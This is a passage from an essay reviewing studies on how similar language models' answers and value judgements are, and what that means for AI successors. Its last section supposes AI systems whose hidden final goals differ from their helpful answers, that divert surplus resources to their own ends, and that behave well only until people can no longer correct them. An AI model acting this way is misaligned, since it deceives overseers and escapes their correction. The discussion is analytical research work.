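Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 language models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions from real users. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. Near-identical texts have a similarity score close to 1, and randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the rival companies DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

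Random pairs are a weak comparison because two answers to the same question share a topic, and often a format, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity.

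Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, who had reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 answers from 15 other models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5 per cent and a weaver in only 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, though they don't claim to have disproved one. Their correction does little to reduce the worry about convergence, since one dominant metaphor is hardly more diverse than two. But the models do produce rarer metaphors, and Schaeffer and colleagues could make answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

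*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses a simpler test, without embeddings. In it, 105 models from more than twenty developers gave one-word answers to 96 requests, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. When asked just to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the responses.

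Unlike the embedding studies, the census has a human comparison. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded the first answers that American undergraduates gave around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 36 per cent of the students' replies and 69 per cent of the models'. Only 31 per cent of the students named an oak. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap remains if each model gets a single vote. The models were more varied than the students when naming a country. Two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

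Parikh also scores how far each model departs from the rest. Apart from a small correction for answers that no other model gave, the score for an answer is

−log₂(share of the other models' answers that match it)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models give it and 3 bits if an eighth do. Average scores range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Some of Phi-4's unusual answers are errors, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general habits would predict, so who built a model makes some difference.

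### More alike in some ways than others

Whether models are growing more alike depends on what we measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, which cover vocabulary, grammar, layout and tone as well as meaning. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_random is the average distance between randomly paired answers, D_inter the distance between two models' answers to the same question, and D_intra the distance between one model's answers to it. If N is 1, switching to another model changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. For embeddings,

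N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.91

N is only 0.34 for overlap in exact wording and about 0.1 for the way answers open. Qiu and colleagues summarize this as models saying similar things in different words. People also rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, and their ratings correlated better with a sentence-by-sentence comparison (0.61) than with embeddings of whole answers (0.42).

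Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model grew closer together on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Different models moved 10 per cent closer together on the embedding measure but 9.6 per cent further apart on the sentence-by-sentence measure. So newer models repeat themselves more but have not consistently become more like one another. Some of the divergence between models is trivial for plurality, since the biggest increase was in how they end their answers. The fifteen models also differ in size and design, so the trend may have more than one cause.

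The census is also inconclusive about convergence. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers, but several recent Claude models moved away from them. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from flagships.

### Similar value judgements

People who classify things the same way may disagree about how to live, so questions about choices are more relevant to the plurality objection than questions about classification. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the main value behind each option (in this case, fulfilment and stability). The researchers grouped these values under four headings, then had GPT-4o and models from DeepSeek and Google choose between the options.

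Each value's score was its average win rate against each of the other three. "Benevolence & Connection" came last for all three models. "Exploration & Growth" ranked above both it and "Security & Stability", but did not differ significantly from "Achievement & Impact". Three companies had therefore produced models with much the same order of priorities, at least for this kind of advice.

Two models can rank their priorities in the same order and still disagree about many particular cases. Suppose that both face the same 100 dilemmas between growth and security, and each chooses growth 60 times. They might agree on all 100 dilemmas, or only on the 20 in which both choose growth. Growth would have a 60% win rate for each model either way, but in the second case the models would give people opposite advice on 80 dilemmas.

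In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models and 500 people. About half the people judged what would be reasonable, and half what would be ideal. For the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours. The models' answers usually fell within the range of the people's, but they were more favourable to governments and companies. For example, the median answer for how long the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before removal was 10 days among people and 90 days among models.

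The models' answers were generally closer together than people's. Patel and colleagues measured spread by the typical distance from the median answer, which they report for 22 questions. The models were less spread out than people on 13 of these, more spread out on five, and equally spread out on four. On detention, the models leaned the same way but did not agree on a number. Their typical distance from the median was 60 days, compared with 8 for people.

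Models that share judgements can also share mistakes. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models agreed with one another more than with trained experts who had watched the lessons on video. Combining the models' ratings made them a worse guide to how much the pupils learned, even when only unanimous ratings counted. This matters to anyone who wants many powers as a guard against moral error, because a majority vote among AIs can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

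### How far to trust measures of values

Most of these methods infer values from short answers to fixed questions. According to Parikh, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, used another such method and found that models rank states of the world almost identically when they have to choose between them. A forced choice rules out compromises and replies such as "it depends", and two advisers may differ most in those answers.

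Small changes to a question or to a model's settings can also change how much models seem to agree. Parikh's models answered "diamond" 30 per cent of the time when asked to name a gemstone, but 88 per cent of the time when asked to name "a precious stone". When they had to name a painter in one word, they mostly chose Picasso, but with no length limit their most common choice was Vincent van Gogh. Some models reason step by step before they answer, and when Parikh switched this off in 25 of them, 22 gave less conventional answers. If agreement about gemstones is this sensitive to wording, the answers to a single question about liberty or loyalty are weak evidence that models agree about either.

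Chen and colleagues did check for one such effect by reversing the order of the two options, and about 92.5 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. They acknowledge that assigning only one value to each option is a deeper problem. Someone who stays in a small town may want stability, but may also be looking after a parent. If GPT-4o labels that option "stability", the study counts a model that chooses it because of the parent as preferring security to growth.

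### Where the likeness comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and usually train it further to give answers that people prefer or that are correct. Models could become alike because developers use the same text, tune models in similar ways, or train new models on the outputs of older ones. Patel and colleagues suggest the first two causes, and Jiang and colleagues suggest the first and third, but neither study tests them.

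Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested what fine-tuning contributes. They fine-tuned a small base model from Meta on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it the format of a metaphor. None of the 30 was about the five test topics. For most of these topics, the tuned model still used one comparison more than any other, a pattern it must have learned before fine-tuning.

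Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each topic to the examples. When they added the metaphor the model already favoured, it appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers. When they added one comparing time to a sandwich, the model didn't use it and still compared time to a river in about half of its answers. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones. That is slightly too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model.

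They also got base models to converge without any tuning, by starting each reply with "Sure! Happy to help." Meta's model then compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers. Two base models from other developers compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of theirs. All three compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge more often than to anything else. Pretraining seems to give models a strong tendency to use certain metaphors, some of which they share.

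Parikh's results mostly agree. One open model, OLMo 3.1, matched the most common answer in the census 23 per cent of the time as a base model and 54 per cent after fine-tuning, and later training changed little. But the base model already ranked that answer first among the leading candidates in 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. The word "serendipity" is an exception. The base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the most common choice, at 14 per cent. The fine-tuning data included an artificial random-word tool, written by another model, that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

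This looks like a quirk passing from one model to another through training data, but Parikh treats it only as a correlation. A proper test would train the same base model with and without those examples. Two DeepSeek models suggest that learning from other models' outputs can't be the whole explanation. They share a base model, and both were trained partly on text written by models. Yet one gives fairly conventional answers, while the other is the third most unusual of the 105, partly because it chooses more randomly among possible answers. Their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories.

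Later training can also make different developers' models more similar. Qiu and colleagues followed two sets of models through training and found that the embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training, even as their opening phrases grew more distinct.

The evidence that tuning matters is therefore fairly direct, while the evidence that shared pretraining data matters is indirect. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text, so they can't say what in it leads models to describe time as a river. For the plurality objection, the source of the similarity matters less than the fact that it can arise without anyone planning it. Rival companies that use similar text and methods may build similar systems even while competing hard. But the two DeepSeek models show that developers can also make systems differ. A developer who wanted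 an AI with unusual values might have to aim for them.

### From answers to final goals

Even if AI models all gave the same answers, we would learn little about their final goals. An AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips and one whose final goal was for everyone to flourish would both have good reason to name an oak, recommend 24 hours' notice and give sensible advice about moving to a city, because people are more likely to trust and use an AI that does. A survey of their answers might therefore not reveal how different their goals are.

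It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer different final goals from different styles. Two paperclip-makers from different companies would differ on many of the 25 measures if, as might happen, one wrote in cheerful bullet points and the other in long, formal paragraphs. So the finding that models are becoming more distinct in wording is not reassuring about their final goals, just as the finding about oaks is not alarming.

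A chatbot's answers may not express goals of its own. The same model may help one customer write a sermon and another write an atheist pamphlet, and what it writes depends mostly on what each customer wants. An AI successor would be in charge of the long-term future and might have no customer to serve.

Evidence about final goals would have to come from what AI systems do. Researchers could give systems from different developers long tasks with partly open-ended instructions and more money or computing power than the tasks require, then see how each system uses the surplus. If several systems kept diverting it to the same end, even when this made them do the task worse, that similarity would be much more worrying than a shared fondness for serendipity. The test would still have limits, because a system that expected people to correct it might behave well until they no longer could. A successor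 might also come from training methods that nobody uses today, and its values could change afterwards through competition, reflection or a merger with a rival.

Having several AI developers does not guarantee several sets of values. A hundred companies that train their models on the same web text and on each other's outputs could produce a hundred successors with the same blind spots. In models of the optimal number of powerholders, these successors would be equivalent to far fewer than a hundred randomly chosen people. Anyone relying on plurality as a safeguard should look at how the systems differ, not just at the number of companies.

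But the similarity researchers have measured so far isn't unified value either. The three models in Chen and colleagues' study gave some weight to all four kinds of value, and all put more weight on security in a women's advice forum than in a careers forum. A system with a narrow goal would not change its priorities with the subject unless doing so served that goal. If successors inherited this shared mixture as their final goals, their worlds might resemble one another and still contain adventure, safety, achievement and love, though critics could reasonably object that love ranked last.
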